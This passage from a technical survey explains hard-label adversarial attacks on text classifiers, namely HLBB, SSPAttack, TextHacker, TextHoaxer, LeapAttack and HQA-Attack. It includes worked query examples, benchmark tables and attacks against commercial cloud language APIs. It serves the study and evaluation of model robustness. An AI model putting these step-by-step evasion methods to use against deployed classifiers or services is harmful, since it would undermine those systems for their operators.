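TextAttack's version of the genetic attack gives a rough idea of how much a stricter fluency check lowers the success rate. The original paper reported 97.0% success against a small network on IMDB, whereas TextAttack's version reached 73.0%. Morris and colleagues expected a drop because their version compares each new word with the original word, not with the previous replacement. But the two attacks were tested on different victim models, and Morris and colleagues used only 100 reviews.

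### What happened when researchers tightened the constraints

Morris and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this effect in 2020, using score-based attacks. They asked online workers whether replacing one word with another generally preserves the meaning of a sentence, and used the answers to set a minimum word similarity of 0.9. They then generated texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds, from 0.95 to 0.99, and collected ten judgements on each of 100 texts per threshold. At 0.98, people agreed on average that the changes preserved the meaning. Morris and colleagues applied these two thresholds and LanguageTool to TextFooler to produce TFAdjusted.

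The stricter attack produced better texts. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means "agree", the average rating for preserved meaning rose from 3.37 to 4.18 on MR and from 3.05 to 3.94 on Yelp. People trying to tell real MR reviews from altered ones were right 58.8% of the time, down from 69.2%, where guessing would give 50%. But most attacks on BERT now failed. The table also shows the success rate after removing one constraint at a time from TFAdjusted. MNLI is a dataset similar to SNLI, with more varied text.

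| Dataset | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | Without the word threshold | Without the sentence threshold | Without LanguageTool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% | 5.8% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% | 11.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% | 9.0% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% | 44.4% | 15.4% |

The word threshold accounts for most of the fall, while LanguageTool made a difference of less than two percentage points on every dataset. This small difference doesn't show that grammatical adversarial text is easy to produce, because LanguageTool was applied after two strict thresholds had already removed most candidates, and it misses many of the wrong verb forms that those thresholds favour. Morris and colleagues report that the altered texts contained no new grammatical errors, but they used LanguageTool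 both to filter the texts and to count the errors.

Morris and colleagues concluded that BERT was relatively robust to synonym replacement when the texts had to keep their meaning and grammar. Chiang and Lee's later findings make that conclusion less certain. Some of TFAdjusted's successes were ungrammatical and shouldn't count, which would make BERT look more robust. But a word threshold of 0.9 removes right-sense synonyms along with the bad candidates, so some of TFAdjusted's failures may come from poor candidates rather than the classifier's strength. An attack with better synonyms might succeed more often under equally strict rules.

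The effect on queries depended on the search method. On MR, TextFooler's greedy search averaged 77.0 queries per text under its original constraints but 27.1 under the strict ones, because it soon ran out of candidates. The genetic attack's search rose from 3,226 to 4,432. If these averages include failed attempts, as seems likely, greedy search rose from about 85 queries per success to about 256, and genetic search from roughly 3,400 to 37,000. An attack can therefore have a lower average just because it fails sooner.

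TextFooler reported higher success than the genetic attack, but its constraints were looser. When the same comparison put both searches under equal constraints, genetic search did slightly better than TextFooler's greedy search, though it used more than 40 times as many queries. Under TextFooler's constraints, genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of MR reviews and greedy search on 91.1%. Under the strict constraints, the figures were 12.0% and 10.6%. Comparisons of hard-label attacks should likewise use the same candidate sets, thresholds and grammar checks for every attack before attributing a difference in results to the search.

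## Starting from random replacements and working back

Most hard-label attacks start by replacing words at random until the classifier's label is wrong, because the label provides little information while the text is still correctly classified. They then put back as many original words as they can while keeping the label wrong, and look for better synonyms for the words that are still changed.

### A query ledger for one sentence

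Suppose a classifier labels the ten-word review "a warm and funny film with a truly lovely ending" as positive. Four of the words are stop words, so the attack can replace the other six. Each replacement lowers the classifier's internal score, and the label turns negative once the score has fallen by at least 11 points. Replacing "lovely" with "charming" lowers the score by 7 points, replacing "funny" with "comical" lowers it by 4, and the other four replacements lower it by 1 each. The attacker sees only the label, not the score.

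| Query | Change | Points removed in total | Label | Words changed after the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | warm → balmy | 1 | positive | 1 |
| 2 | film → picture | 2 | positive | 2 |
| 3 | truly → genuinely | 3 | positive | 3 |
| 4 | ending → finale | 4 | positive | 4 |
| 5 | funny → comical | 8 | positive | 5 |
| 6 | lovely → charming | 15 | negative | 6 |
| 7 | balmy → warm | 14 | negative | 5 |
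| 8 | picture → film | 13 | negative | 4 |
| 9 | genuinely → truly | 12 | negative | 3 |
| 10 | finale → ending | 11 | negative | 2 |
| 11 | comical → funny | 7 | positive, so the attack undoes it | 2 |
| 12 | charming → lovely | 4 | positive, so the attack undoes it | 2 |

Initialisation takes six queries and leaves 60% of the words changed. Six attempts to restore words then lower the perturbation rate to 20%, for a total of 12 queries. The result is "a warm and comical film with a truly charming ending". The attack can't do better with these replacements, since no single replacement removes 11 points.

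HLBB, as its paper describes it, would probably have failed on this sentence. It picks 30% of the positions at random, replaces those words one at a time, and stops there even if the label is still correct. That allows only three replacements in a ten-word sentence, and here the label changes only if both "funny" and "lovely" are replaced. If HLBB picks from the six replaceable words, it replaces both one time in five. Later versions seem to have dropped this limit. Guo and colleagues describe the same initialisation as continuing until the label changes, and in their tests on AG News, HLBB still had 39.3% of the words changed after 100 queries per text.

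TextHacker, the attack by Yu and colleagues, draws a random candidate for every word at once and queries the whole text. It could have replaced all six words and changed the label with its first query. But it can't stop early when two or three replacements would have been enough, so it has more words to restore.

### How the order of restoring can trap the search

Suppose the attack tries to restore "funny" first, at query 7. The other five replacements still remove exactly 11 points, so the label stays negative and the attack keeps the original word. All five replacements are now needed, so each further attempt to restore a word brings back the positive label. The attack ends after the same 12 queries with five changed words, a perturbation rate of 50%. This is twice the 25% limit used in several papers, so the text would count as a failure under that limit.

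In this example, the attack falls into this trap only if it tries "funny" before all four weak replacements, which happens one time in five with a random order. A tester can save the text from query 6 and restore it a second time in a new random order, which takes six more queries and lowers the risk to one in 25.

HLBB first restores each word separately in the fully changed text, using one query per word, and discards any restoration that brings back the correct label. It then restores the other words one by one, starting with the word whose restoration made the text most similar to the original, and stops at the first failure. This order reflects how far each replacement moved the meaning, not how much the wrong label depends on it. If "funny" ranks first, HLBB falls into the trap. If it ranks third, HLBB restores two weak words, fails on "funny" and stops with four changed words, although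 it could still have restored the other two weak words.

A wrong choice is also hard to reverse. Guo and colleagues object that greedy searches of this kind make each decision permanent, so the set of positions they can change keeps shrinking and some good solutions become unreachable. HLBB's next stage works only on positions that are still changed, so once the attack has restored "funny", it can't bring back "comical". It can only look for a stronger synonym at another position. If another replacement for "warm" removed 4 points instead of 1, the attack could then restore the three remaining weak words.

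### HLBB: a population of altered texts

HLBB improves the restored text with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate texts and repeatedly combines and alters them. The classifier already mislabels every text in the population, and the algorithm searches for versions that are more similar to the original.

The basic operation, mutation, works on one changed position. HLBB first tries the original word there and keeps it if the label stays wrong. Otherwise it tries every synonym in the candidate set, discards those that bring back the correct label, and takes the one that makes the text most similar to the original, provided that the similarity doesn't fall. HLBB creates the first population by mutating each changed position once, always starting from the same restored text.

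For each new generation, HLBB draws two parents from the population and builds 29 new texts by crossover, taking each word at random from one parent or the other. It filters these texts by label and by similarity to the original, then mutates each remaining text at one random position. It also carries over the best text so far unchanged. The process runs for at most 100 generations, with no more than 25 mutations per position.

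HLBB only slightly favors parents that are more similar to the original text. It chooses a text with similarity z with probability proportional to exp(z), so a text with similarity 0.9 is e^0.1 ≈ 1.11 times as likely to become a parent as one with similarity 0.8. Most of the improvement must therefore come from mutation and from discarding weaker texts.

Maheshwary and colleagues measured what each stage contributes by leaving stages out. The table gives the perturbation rate and semantic similarity for attacks on BERT.

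| Stages used | IMDB | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialisation only | 20.1%, 0.60 | 24.3%, 0.57 | 34.6%, 0.22 |
| Initialisation and restoring words | 6.0%, 0.80 | 9.7%, 0.74 | 21.0%, 0.26 |
| Initialisation and genetic algorithm | 4.2%, 0.81 | 7.2%, 0.74 | 18.0%, 0.37 |
| All three | 3.1%, 0.89 | 6.7%, 0.80 | 16.7%, 0.45 |

On IMDB, the rate falls by 17 percentage points, 14 of them from restoring words alone. The genetic algorithm can also achieve most of this reduction, but it ran at least five times slower when it started from the unrestored text. On SNLI, where the average text has eight words, even the full method achieved a similarity of only 0.45.

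The full method changed 10.7% of the words on MR, with a similarity of 0.67, and 12.2% on AG News. These figures come without a stated query budget, and HLBB changed more words in later tests with fixed budgets. When Guo and colleagues gave it 1,000 queries per IMDB review, including initialisation, it still changed 18.8% of the words, six times the rate in the original paper. On MR, the rate was 31.0% after 50 queries and 24.1% after 150.

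Yu and colleagues got much better results from HLBB with 2,000 queries, changing 4.8% of words on IMDB and 11.4% on MR. They allowed only four synonyms per word, so each mutation took far fewer queries. They also counted only texts with less than 25% of their words changed, which removed the worst texts from the average.

### Why a population uses so many queries

Every new text in a population needs its own query, because a single different word may restore the correct label even if the model misclassified the text's parents.

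In HLBB, crossover produces 29 texts to query per generation. Mutating one position takes up to 51 more queries, one for the original word and 50 for the candidates. If all 29 texts survive and HLBB mutates each one, the generation can take 29 + 29 × 51 = 1,508 queries. The part-of-speech filter removes some candidates, and the limit on mutations per position also lowers the total. But creating the first population from the two changed words in the ledger could still take 102 queries, more than some papers allow for the whole attack.

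In the HQA-Attack paper, Liu and colleagues also attribute most of HLBB's wasted queries to the large candidate set it maintains. But some of the waste comes simply from the order of steps in mutation. According to its paper, HLBB queries every candidate word and then picks the most similar one that keeps the label wrong. The attacker could find the same word by ranking the candidates by similarity first, then querying from the top until one gives a wrong label. If the fifth candidate is the first to work, this takes five queries instead of 50.

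### SSPAttack: improving a single text

*SSPAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) works on one text at a time instead of a population. It first replaces words at random, then restores original words much as HLBB does, and then tries to move each remaining replacement closer to the original word. It repeats the last two steps for several rounds.

Suppose "charming" still stands in for "lovely". SSPAttack picks five synonyms of "lovely" at random and queries the classifier with each one in the text. Suppose only "adorable" and "handsome" keep the label wrong, and the attack picks "adorable" as its anchor. It then takes the candidates that are at least as close to "adorable" as to "lovely" and tries them in order of their similarity to "lovely" until one gives the wrong label. If the second one works, the attack has found its new word in seven queries, while HLBB's mutation might need 51.

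The attack saves queries by assuming that words close to a successful replacement are likely to succeed too. It measures closeness with word vectors unrelated to the victim model, so it may skip a better synonym that trying every candidate would have found.

After finding a new word for a position, SSPAttack starts again from the original review and inserts the replacements one by one, querying the classifier after each, until the label is wrong. Any position it hasn't reached by then goes back to its original word, which gives the attack a second way to reduce the number of changes. The order is random but favours replacements that are far from the original word. If d is the squared distance between the two word vectors, the probability of being inserted first is proportional to exp(d), so a replacement with d = 1.0 is about 1.6 times as likely to go first as one with d = 0.5.

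If three attempts to improve a text fail, SSPAttack returns to a version from three or four rounds earlier, which may undo a bad decision about restoring words.

According to the paper's text, the anchor is the successful synonym most similar to the original word, but in the pseudocode it is the first successful synonym in the sample. The text's version gives a better anchor for the same five queries.

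Liu and colleagues report that, on BERT, SSPAttack changed 10.6% of words on MR, with a similarity of 0.735, while HLBB changed 13.3%, with a similarity of 0.646. On IMDB, SSPAttack changed 2.5% of words, with a similarity of 0.909, and HLBB changed 3.4%, with a similarity of 0.869. Liu and colleagues don't state the query budget for these results. In a separate test on IMDB, with WordLSTM as the target, SSPAttack did better than HLBB at every budget from 100 to 1,000 queries. They call this the "optimizing" budget, which suggests that it doesn't count the queries used for initialisation, whereas the budgets of Guo and colleagues do.

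The paper does give a query budget for its test on Google Cloud's language service, where each attack was allowed 750 queries per review on 100 MR reviews. SSPAttack changed 7.7% of the words with a similarity of 0.803, while TextHoaxer changed 8.1% with a similarity of 0.748. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues included SSPAttack in their 2026 comparisons, so those papers don't independently check its results.

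### TextHacker: learning which words matter

HLBB and SSPAttack use each label to accept or reject a text and then discard the label. TextHacker keeps a record in a table of weights for each position, with one weight for the original word and one for each of its four synonyms. All the weights start at zero.

The attack's local search selects up to five changed words, favouring positions with a low total weight. It replaces each with the original word or another candidate, favouring candidates with high weights, and submits the new text as one query. If the label is still wrong, the attack keeps the new text. Otherwise, it returns to the previous text. It updates the weights in both cases.

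In the example sentence with all six words replaced, suppose the search changes "picture" back to "film" and the label stays wrong. "Film" gains 0.5 and "picture" loses 1.0, so the position's total falls by 0.5 and the attack treats it as less important. If changing "charming" back to "lovely" restores the correct label, "lovely" loses 0.5 and "charming" gains 1.0. That position's total rises by 0.5, and the search becomes less likely to change it.

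These weights are noisy when the search changes several words at once. If it restores "film" and "lovely" in the same query, the correct label returns and both positions gain weight, although only "lovely" affected the label. The attack needs many queries to average out such errors.

TextHacker also keeps a population of four texts. In each generation, it makes two more by recombination, which mixes two existing texts word by word and favours words with higher weights. All six texts then go through eight steps of local search, and the attack keeps the four wrongly labelled texts with the fewest changed words. The algorithm counts 6 × 8 = 48 queries per generation, so 2,000 queries allow about 41 generations. A population of 30 would mean 45 texts and 360 queries per generation, so 2,000 queries would allow only five.

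Yu and colleagues tested TextHacker and HLBB with populations of four and 30 texts, attacking BERT on IMDB with 2,000 queries. Increasing TextHacker's population from four to 30 barely changed its success rate, from 81.5% to 80.6%, but raised its perturbation rate from 3.4% to 4.7%. Cutting HLBB's population from 30 to four lowered its success rate from 77.0% to 65.3% and improved its perturbation rate only from 4.8% to 4.5%. A smaller population alone therefore doesn't fix HLBB, perhaps because its random crossover needs more varied texts.

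The weight table mainly reduced the number of changes. Without it, the same search succeeded on 79.6% of the reviews but changed 6.2% of the words. Replacing local search with HLBB's mutation gave almost the same results, with 79.1% success and 6.1% of the words changed.

The main results below are again for BERT and 2,000 queries. An attack counts as a success only if it changed less than 25% of the text's words.

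| Dataset | TextHacker: success, words changed | HLBB: success, words changed |
|---|---|---|
| MR | 73.1%, 11.4% | 65.8%, 11.4% |
| AG News | 63.2%, 11.9% | 54.7%, 13.4% |
| Yahoo | 87.2%, 6.3% | 82.0%, 7.7% |
| Yelp | 63.2%, 6.7% | 57.1%, 8.2% |
| IMDB | 81.5%, 3.4% | 77.0%, 4.8% |

On IMDB, TextHacker changed fewer words than HLBB, but its semantic similarity was lower (0.823 against 0.849). This is unsurprising because TextHacker minimises the number of changed words and never computes sentence similarity during the search. Skipping that calculation saves computing time but doesn't reduce the number of queries.

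Fewer changes can still damage a sentence, as one of the paper's examples shows. TextHacker turned a short positive review into "A gripping films, played with representations that sunt all devaluted and touching." "A" doesn't agree with "films", "sunt" is Latin for "are", and "devaluted" is not an English word. The attack changed four of the twelve words, which is more than the 25% that the paper allows elsewhere.

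TextHacker probably loses much of its advantage when queries are scarce. With 100 queries, it can complete about two generations, too few for the weights to become reliable. Liang and colleagues tested TextHacker and HLBB at that limit and report that their own attack, which starts from the original text, struck a better balance between success and the number of words changed.

### What happens when initialisation fails

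If random replacements never change the label, these attacks have no adversarial text to improve. SSPAttack stops and returns nothing. TextHacker keeps drawing new texts until the budget runs out, so a failed attack can use all 2,000 queries. HLBB uses fewer because it replaces at most 30% of the words, or about 64 in a 215-word review, but it fails on texts that would have needed a few more replacements.

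Guo and colleagues used the same initialisation for every hard-label attack in their comparison, so the success rate is the same for all of them and measures only the initialisation. Against BERT on AG News, it was 78.0% with 100 queries and 87.7% with 300. With 100 queries, 22% of the texts never reached the stage in which the attacks differ. The averages for words changed and similarity cover only the texts on which the initialisation succeeded.

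Yu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if its perturbation rate is within a 25% limit. If the search doesn't restore enough of the original words, the attack fails even though the classifier mislabels the text. Their success rates therefore also depend on the search, and can be lower than those of Guo and colleagues even with a larger query budget.

A failed initialisation is weak evidence that the classifier is robust on that text. Random replacements can work against each other, because one synonym may shift the classifier's prediction for a review towards negative while another shifts it towards positive. Twenty random replacements may therefore fail even when two well-chosen ones might have changed the label. Repeating the random initialisation can help. If each run has an even chance of success on a given text, three independent runs will all fail only one time in eight.

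Allowing any word as a replacement would also make initialisation easier, but Maheshwary and colleagues found that the later stages did not make up for the poorer start. When they initialised with random words from the vocabulary instead of synonyms, the final perturbation rate on MR rose from 10.7% to 18.0% and similarity fell from 0.67 to 0.53. Zhu and colleagues argue that initialisation limits both the success rate and the text quality of two-stage attacks in general, and they instead build adversarial examples directly from the original text.

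## Estimating a direction from labels

TextHoaxer and two later attacks, LeapAttack and HQA-Attack, also begin with random replacements. Unlike HLBB and SSPAttack, each then looks for better synonyms by estimating a direction in the space of word vectors and choosing a real word that lies roughly in that direction.

In the ten-word review from the query ledger, the attack had "a warm and comical film with a truly charming ending" after restoring words. The next step is to look for a better replacement for "lovely" than "charming". The attack picks five of the 50 candidates at random and queries the text with each one in place of "charming". It also subtracts the vector of "charming" from each candidate's vector to get the move from "charming" to that candidate. Real word vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two.

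| Word tried | Move from "charming" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| adorable | (2, 0) | negative (wrong) |
| handsome | (1, 1) | negative (wrong) |
| pretty | (−1, 1) | positive |
| sweet | (0, −2) | positive |
| nice | (−2, 0) | positive |

The moves that kept the label wrong average (1.5, 0.5), and the moves that brought back the correct label average (−1, −0.33). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (2.5, 0.83), which points from words that fail towards words that work. The attack compares this direction with the moves to all 50 candidates, including the 45 it hasn't tried. If the move to "delightful" is (3, 1), it points in exactly this direction, and the attack chooses "delightful" after five queries.

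This method adapts the gradient estimate from image attacks, replacing small random steps with synonyms. Only LeapAttack weights its samples by their labels this way. TextHoaxer and HQA-Attack compute their directions from similarity scores, which require no queries, and use labels only to check that a text is still misclassified.

### TextHoaxer

TextHoaxer works on a single text and represents it with a perturbation matrix P, with one row per word. Row pᵢ is the current word's vector minus the original word's vector, so it is zero wherever the word is unchanged. To turn a matrix back into a text, the attack adds each row to the original word's vector and takes the nearest word in the candidate set. The set includes the original word, so the attack restores that word once the row is short enough.

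Ye and colleagues split each row into a magnitude and a direction, pᵢ = γᵢρᵢ, and look for the matrix that minimises

−λ₁ Sim(x, x′) + λ₂ Σ‖pᵢ‖² + λ₃ Σ|γᵢ|, subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x).

The similarity term rewards overall closeness to the original text. Used alone, it could change every row of the matrix, including those for words that had not been replaced. The pairwise term penalises each replacement for its distance from the word it replaces, and the sparsity term is meant to keep the number of changed words low. Ye and colleagues set the similarity weight, λ₁, to 1 and the other two weights to 0.1.

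Each step of the search goes as follows:

1. Draw a matrix U of random numbers and form a neighbouring matrix V = P + βU, with β = 0.5.
2. Turn V into a text v′. Starting from the original text, the attack makes the replacements one at a time, beginning with the longest rows of V, and stops as soon as the label is wrong.
3. Compare the similarity of v′ with that of the current text x′, and estimate the gradient for each row as gᵢ = −[Sim(x, v′) − Sim(x, x′)] uᵢ / β.
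4. Update each row: pᵢ ← pᵢ − η₁(gᵢ + 2λ₂pᵢ), with η₁ = 0.3.
5. Hold the directions ρᵢ fixed and adjust the magnitudes γᵢ with a smaller step size of 0.05.
6. Build the new text, and save it if it is the most similar adversarial text so far.

Suppose the random move raises the similarity from 0.70 to 0.75. Then gᵢ = −0.1uᵢ, and the update becomes pᵢ ← 0.94pᵢ + 0.03uᵢ, so every row moves along its random direction. If the similarity had fallen to 0.65, the update would be pᵢ ← 0.94pᵢ − 0.03uᵢ, and the rows would move the opposite way. The factor 0.94 comes from the pairwise term and pulls each replacement back towards the original word. Acting alone, it would bring a row closer to the original word than to its replacement after 12 steps.

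The magnitude update in step 5 combines the word's effect on similarity, which the attack estimates by removing the word, with a term that shrinks γᵢ. According to the published formula, the shrinking term has no effect once the magnitude falls to 0.1, so it can't reduce a magnitude to zero on its own. Original words probably return mainly through the choice of the nearest word and the early stop in step 2.

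The gradient estimate is crude because every row is updated using the same similarity score. If a random move replaces "comical" with the better "amusing" but also replaces "charming" with the worse "cute", the attack reinforces both moves or reverses both. With 300 numbers per word vector, the matrix for a 20-word review has 6,000 entries. A random direction in 6,000 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 1/√6,000, or 0.013, with the best direction. These errors average out over many iterations, but step 2 takes a query for every replacement, so a budget of 1,000 queries doesn't allow many iterations. In the SSPAttack paper, Liu and colleagues also blame TextHoaxer's random sampling for wasted queries, though they don't measure the waste.

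Even so, TextHoaxer did better than HLBB in every comparison that Ye and colleagues ran with 1,000 queries. Against BERT on MR, it reached a similarity of 0.673 with 11.9% of words changed, compared with 0.625 and 14.5% for HLBB. But when Ye and colleagues asked people to rank the outputs of six attacks on 20 texts by similarity to the original, TextHoaxer and HLBB had the same average rank of 3.39.

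### LeapAttack

Later in 2022, Ye, Chen and colleagues objected in *LeapAttack* that a random direction doesn't correspond to any actual word and may lead to only some of the candidates. Their attack instead samples real candidate words, converts them to vectors to estimate a direction, and then maps that direction back to a word.

Each iteration starts by restoring original words, in the same way as HLBB, until one more would bring back the correct label. For each word that is still changed, the attack then samples k = 5 candidates and queries the text with each. If d_l is the move to candidate l, and μ_l is +1 where the label stays wrong and −1 where it doesn't, the estimated gradient is

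g = (1/(k − 1)) Σ (μ_l − μ̄) d_l,

where μ̄ is the average of the five values of μ_l. In the example above, μ̄ is −0.2, so the successful moves get a weight of 1.2 and the failed ones −0.8. The result is (1.5, 0.5), the same direction as before. Subtracting the average always has this effect: the estimate points from the average failed word to the average successful one.

An average over random samples is called a Monte Carlo estimate. Here it estimates the direction that increases the victim model's score for the wrong class relative to the correct one. Moving in that direction makes the text more firmly misclassified, not more similar to the original. Similarity improves later, when a stronger replacement makes others unnecessary. For example, if the attack replaced "lovely" with a word that lowered the classifier's internal score by 11 points, the next iteration could restore the original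 word "funny".

The attack restores words before it samples because labels provide little information when the text is far from the decision boundary. If all five candidates keep the label wrong, or all five fail to, every weight in the formula is zero and there is no direction. If one candidate in ten keeps the label wrong, all five samples fail 59% of the time, and the attack uses five queries on that position without finding a direction. With ten samples, all of them still fail 35% of the time.

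For every changed word, LeapAttack estimates the direction g and picks the candidate whose move has the highest cosine similarity with it. It then starts again from the original text and makes these replacements until the label is wrong. If ten words are still changed, the estimates alone take 50 queries per iteration.

### What mapping back to words loses

The cosine ignores distance, so a candidate at (6, 2) would tie with "delightful" at (3, 1), although it is twice as far from "charming" and could have a quite different meaning. There may also be no candidate in the estimated direction. Without either of those two, the best match in the example would be "adorable", which is 18 degrees off. With hundreds of dimensions and only 50 candidates, most directions have no candidate near them.

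The victim model also may not respond to the attacker's word vectors in a regular way. In the attacker's vector space, "delightful" may lie between two words that keep the label wrong and still restore the correct label, because the classifier has learned its own representation of each word.

More samples should make the direction more accurate, but they barely changed LeapAttack's results. Against WordLSTM, Ye and colleagues obtained a similarity of 0.718 with three samples per position and 0.713 with ten on AG News, and 0.679 and 0.687 on MR. They take this as a sign that the method is stable. It may also mean that choosing a single word discards most of the extra accuracy. If the moves to all candidates were equally long and at right angles to each other, the best match would always be a sampled word that had already worked, and the direction would add nothing. Synonyms are not spread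 out so evenly, but the more closely they resemble this case, the less the direction can help predict which untested words will work.

The estimated direction is still better than a random choice. When Ye and colleagues replaced it with a random candidate after restoring words, similarity on AG News against WordCNN fell from 0.789 to 0.705, and the perturbation rate rose from 9.0% to 13.3%. Skipping the restoring step had a slightly larger effect, with a similarity of 0.699 and a perturbation rate of 15.5%. They attribute the effect of skipping this step to inaccurate gradients away from the boundary, but restoring words also improves a text directly, so the test can't separate the two effects.

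Their main comparison ran each attack until it stopped improving, so the number of queries differs. The table gives the results for BERT.

| Dataset | HLBB: queries, similarity, words changed | TextHoaxer: queries, similarity, words changed | LeapAttack: queries, similarity, words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 1,905, 0.648, 13.4% | 800, 0.673, 11.8% | 750, 0.680, 10.4% |
| AG News | 7,137, 0.689, 12.8% | 1,400, 0.638, 15.7% | 2,572, 0.699, 10.9% |
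| Yahoo | 6,263, 0.716, 5.9% | 1,500, 0.709, 6.7% | 1,812, 0.720, 4.9% |
| Yelp | 10,431, 0.784, 7.1% | 1,381, 0.746, 9.3% | 2,908, 0.805, 6.0% |
| IMDB | 10,004, 0.875, 3.3% | 1,416, 0.853, 4.9% | 2,795, 0.893, 2.9% |

Part of LeapAttack's lead over TextHoaxer comes from its longer runs. When Ye and colleagues stopped both at TextHoaxer's query count, LeapAttack's similarity was still well ahead on AG News, at 0.688, but slightly behind on Yahoo, at 0.704. LeapAttack also had lower similarity than TextHoaxer on SNLI and both versions of MNLI, although it changed fewer words. This may be because its direction doesn't take similarity into account.

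### HQA-Attack

HQA-Attack changes both the restoring step and the search for synonyms. HLBB and LeapAttack rank the original words once and restore them in that order. But each restored word changes how much similarity the next one would add, so HQA-Attack recalculates the ranking after every restored word. It tries the words from the top of the ranking, and if one brings back the correct label, it tries the next instead of stopping. With n changed words, this can take up to n(n + 1)/2 queries, or 21 for the six words in the ledger.

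Liu and colleagues tested this step separately by building it into LeapAttack. Against WordCNN, LeapAttack's similarity rose from 0.720 to 0.748 on AG News but only from 0.743 to 0.746 on Yahoo.

The attack next puts the positions that are still changed in a random order. The chance that a position comes first is proportional to 1 + cos(v, v′), where v and v′ are the vectors of the original word and its replacement. A replacement with a cosine of 0.9 is thus 1.27 times as likely to come first as one with 0.5. The attack later rebuilds the text from the original, as SSPAttack does, and the words it inserts first are the most likely to stay. This ordering therefore slightly favours keeping the closer synonyms.

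At each position, HQA-Attack first chooses a "transition word", as Liu and colleagues call it. It samples five candidates to replace the original word, queries the model with each, and, from those that keep the label wrong, picks the one that makes the text most similar to the original. Suppose the transition word is "adorable", with a text similarity of 0.80. The attack then samples five synonyms of "adorable" and computes the text's similarity with each. If the similarities are 0.84, 0.78, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.77, the differences from 0.80 are +0.04, −0.02, +0.01, 0 and −0.03. Dividing by the sum of their absolute values, 0.10, gives weights of 0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0 and −0.3. The direction is the weighted sum of the vectors from "adorable" to the five synonyms, so it points towards words that raise the similarity and away from those that lower it.

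The attack computed this direction without using any labels. It then ranks the candidates for "lovely" by how closely the move from "adorable" to each candidate matches the direction, and picks the best match that keeps the classifier's label wrong.

For one position with 50 candidates, choosing the transition word takes five queries, and estimating the direction takes none. The final choice takes one query if the best match works and up to 50 if the attack has to try the whole list. The total is between 6 and 55 queries, compared with 50 for trying every candidate. If five of the 50 candidates keep the label wrong and their places in the ranking are random, the final choice takes 8.5 queries on average, for a total of 13.5. A text with ten changed words would need about 135 queries for one round, not counting the queries for rebuilding the text and restoring words.

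Querying the candidates in order of similarity, which would also speed up HLBB's mutation, takes only 8.5 queries under the same assumptions and always finds the most similar word that works at that position. HQA-Attack's extra five queries are worthwhile only if the estimated direction moves words that work nearer the top of the list. It might do so, because the most similar candidates may be too close to the original word to change the label. However, Liu and colleagues compared their method with choosing a working word at random, not with a ranked search.

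### Results with 1,000 queries

Liu and colleagues gave each attack 1,000 queries per text. These are their results for BERT, with semantic similarity followed by the perturbation rate.

| Dataset | HLBB | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack | HQA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 0.625, 14.5% | 0.673, 11.9% | 0.616, 14.6% | 0.742, 11.1% |
| AG News | 0.605, 17.8% | 0.632, 15.8% | 0.626, 16.1% | 0.738, 11.0% |
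| Yahoo | 0.687, 7.5% | 0.702, 6.8% | 0.667, 7.4% | 0.764, 5.6% |
| Yelp | 0.719, 10.4% | 0.738, 9.6% | 0.727, 9.9% | 0.819, 6.8% |
| IMDB | 0.832, 5.6% | 0.847, 5.2% | 0.840, 5.0% | 0.892, 3.6% |

All four attacks use the same initialisation and so have the same success rate. HQA-Attack has the best similarity and changes the fewest words on every dataset. The figures for HLBB and TextHoaxer match those in the TextHoaxer paper to the last decimal place. Separate runs with random starts are unlikely to agree so closely, so Liu and colleagues probably copied them. For WordCNN on IMDB, they seem to have copied the wrong column, since their table gives TextHoaxer's similarity as 0.888, its WordLSTM result, instead of 0.901. HQA-Attack's similarity of 0.931 is higher than either figure.

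The discrepancy in LeapAttack's results matters more. On MR, the LeapAttack paper reports a similarity of 0.680 with 10.4% of words changed after only 750 queries, whereas Liu and colleagues obtained 0.616 and 14.6% with 1,000. If the LeapAttack paper's figures are right, HQA-Attack still leads clearly on similarity but changes slightly more words than LeapAttack.

Estimating a direction also seems to explain only a small part of HQA-Attack's lead. Liu and colleagues ran a simplified version that restores words and then picks a random working synonym, with no transition word or direction. Against WordCNN on MR, its similarity was 0.742, compared with 0.751 for the full method and 0.632 for LeapAttack. On AG News, the figures were 0.793, 0.827 and 0.720. Better restoring accounts for some of the simplified version's lead over LeapAttack. HQA-Attack can also return to an earlier version of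 the text when it stops improving, as SSPAttack does. SSPAttack estimates no direction, yet its published results for BERT on MR are about as good as HQA-Attack's, although its budget there is unknown.

HQA-Attack again had the highest similarity on all five datasets against T5 and DeBERTa, two language models newer than BERT. On Yahoo, though, it changed more words than TextHoaxer (10.4% versus 7.7% against T5).

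Liu and colleagues also had ten volunteers label 50 altered texts per attack and dataset. The volunteers gave the original label to 87.4% of HQA-Attack's MR texts, compared with 84.8% for TextHoaxer, 84.0% for LeapAttack and 82.6% for HLBB. Even for HQA-Attack, about one label in eight differed from the original. Without a figure for unaltered reviews, it is unclear how many of these differences the attack caused.

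None of the three methods includes grammar in its objective, and the published examples contain errors that word vectors can't detect. HQA-Attack changed "so enamored of her own creation" to "so enthralled of her own creation", but "enthralled" needs a different preposition. LeapAttack replaced "day" with "jours", the French word for "days", in a headline about an upset that makes a town's day.

### Tests on two commercial services

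Liu and colleagues ran TextHoaxer, LeapAttack and HQA-Attack against the language services of Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud. They used 100 MR reviews of at least 20 words and allowed 350 queries per review. They measured perplexity with GPT-2 Large.

| Service | Attack | Similarity | Words changed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | TextHoaxer | 0.761 | 7.18% | 253 |
| Google Cloud | LeapAttack | 0.732 | 10.70% | 295 |
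| Google Cloud | HQA-Attack | 0.818 | 7.12% | 244 |
| Alibaba Cloud | TextHoaxer | 0.783 | 6.19% | 261 |
| Alibaba Cloud | LeapAttack | 0.777 | 7.20% | 285 |
| Alibaba Cloud | HQA-Attack | 0.834 | 6.18% | 255 |

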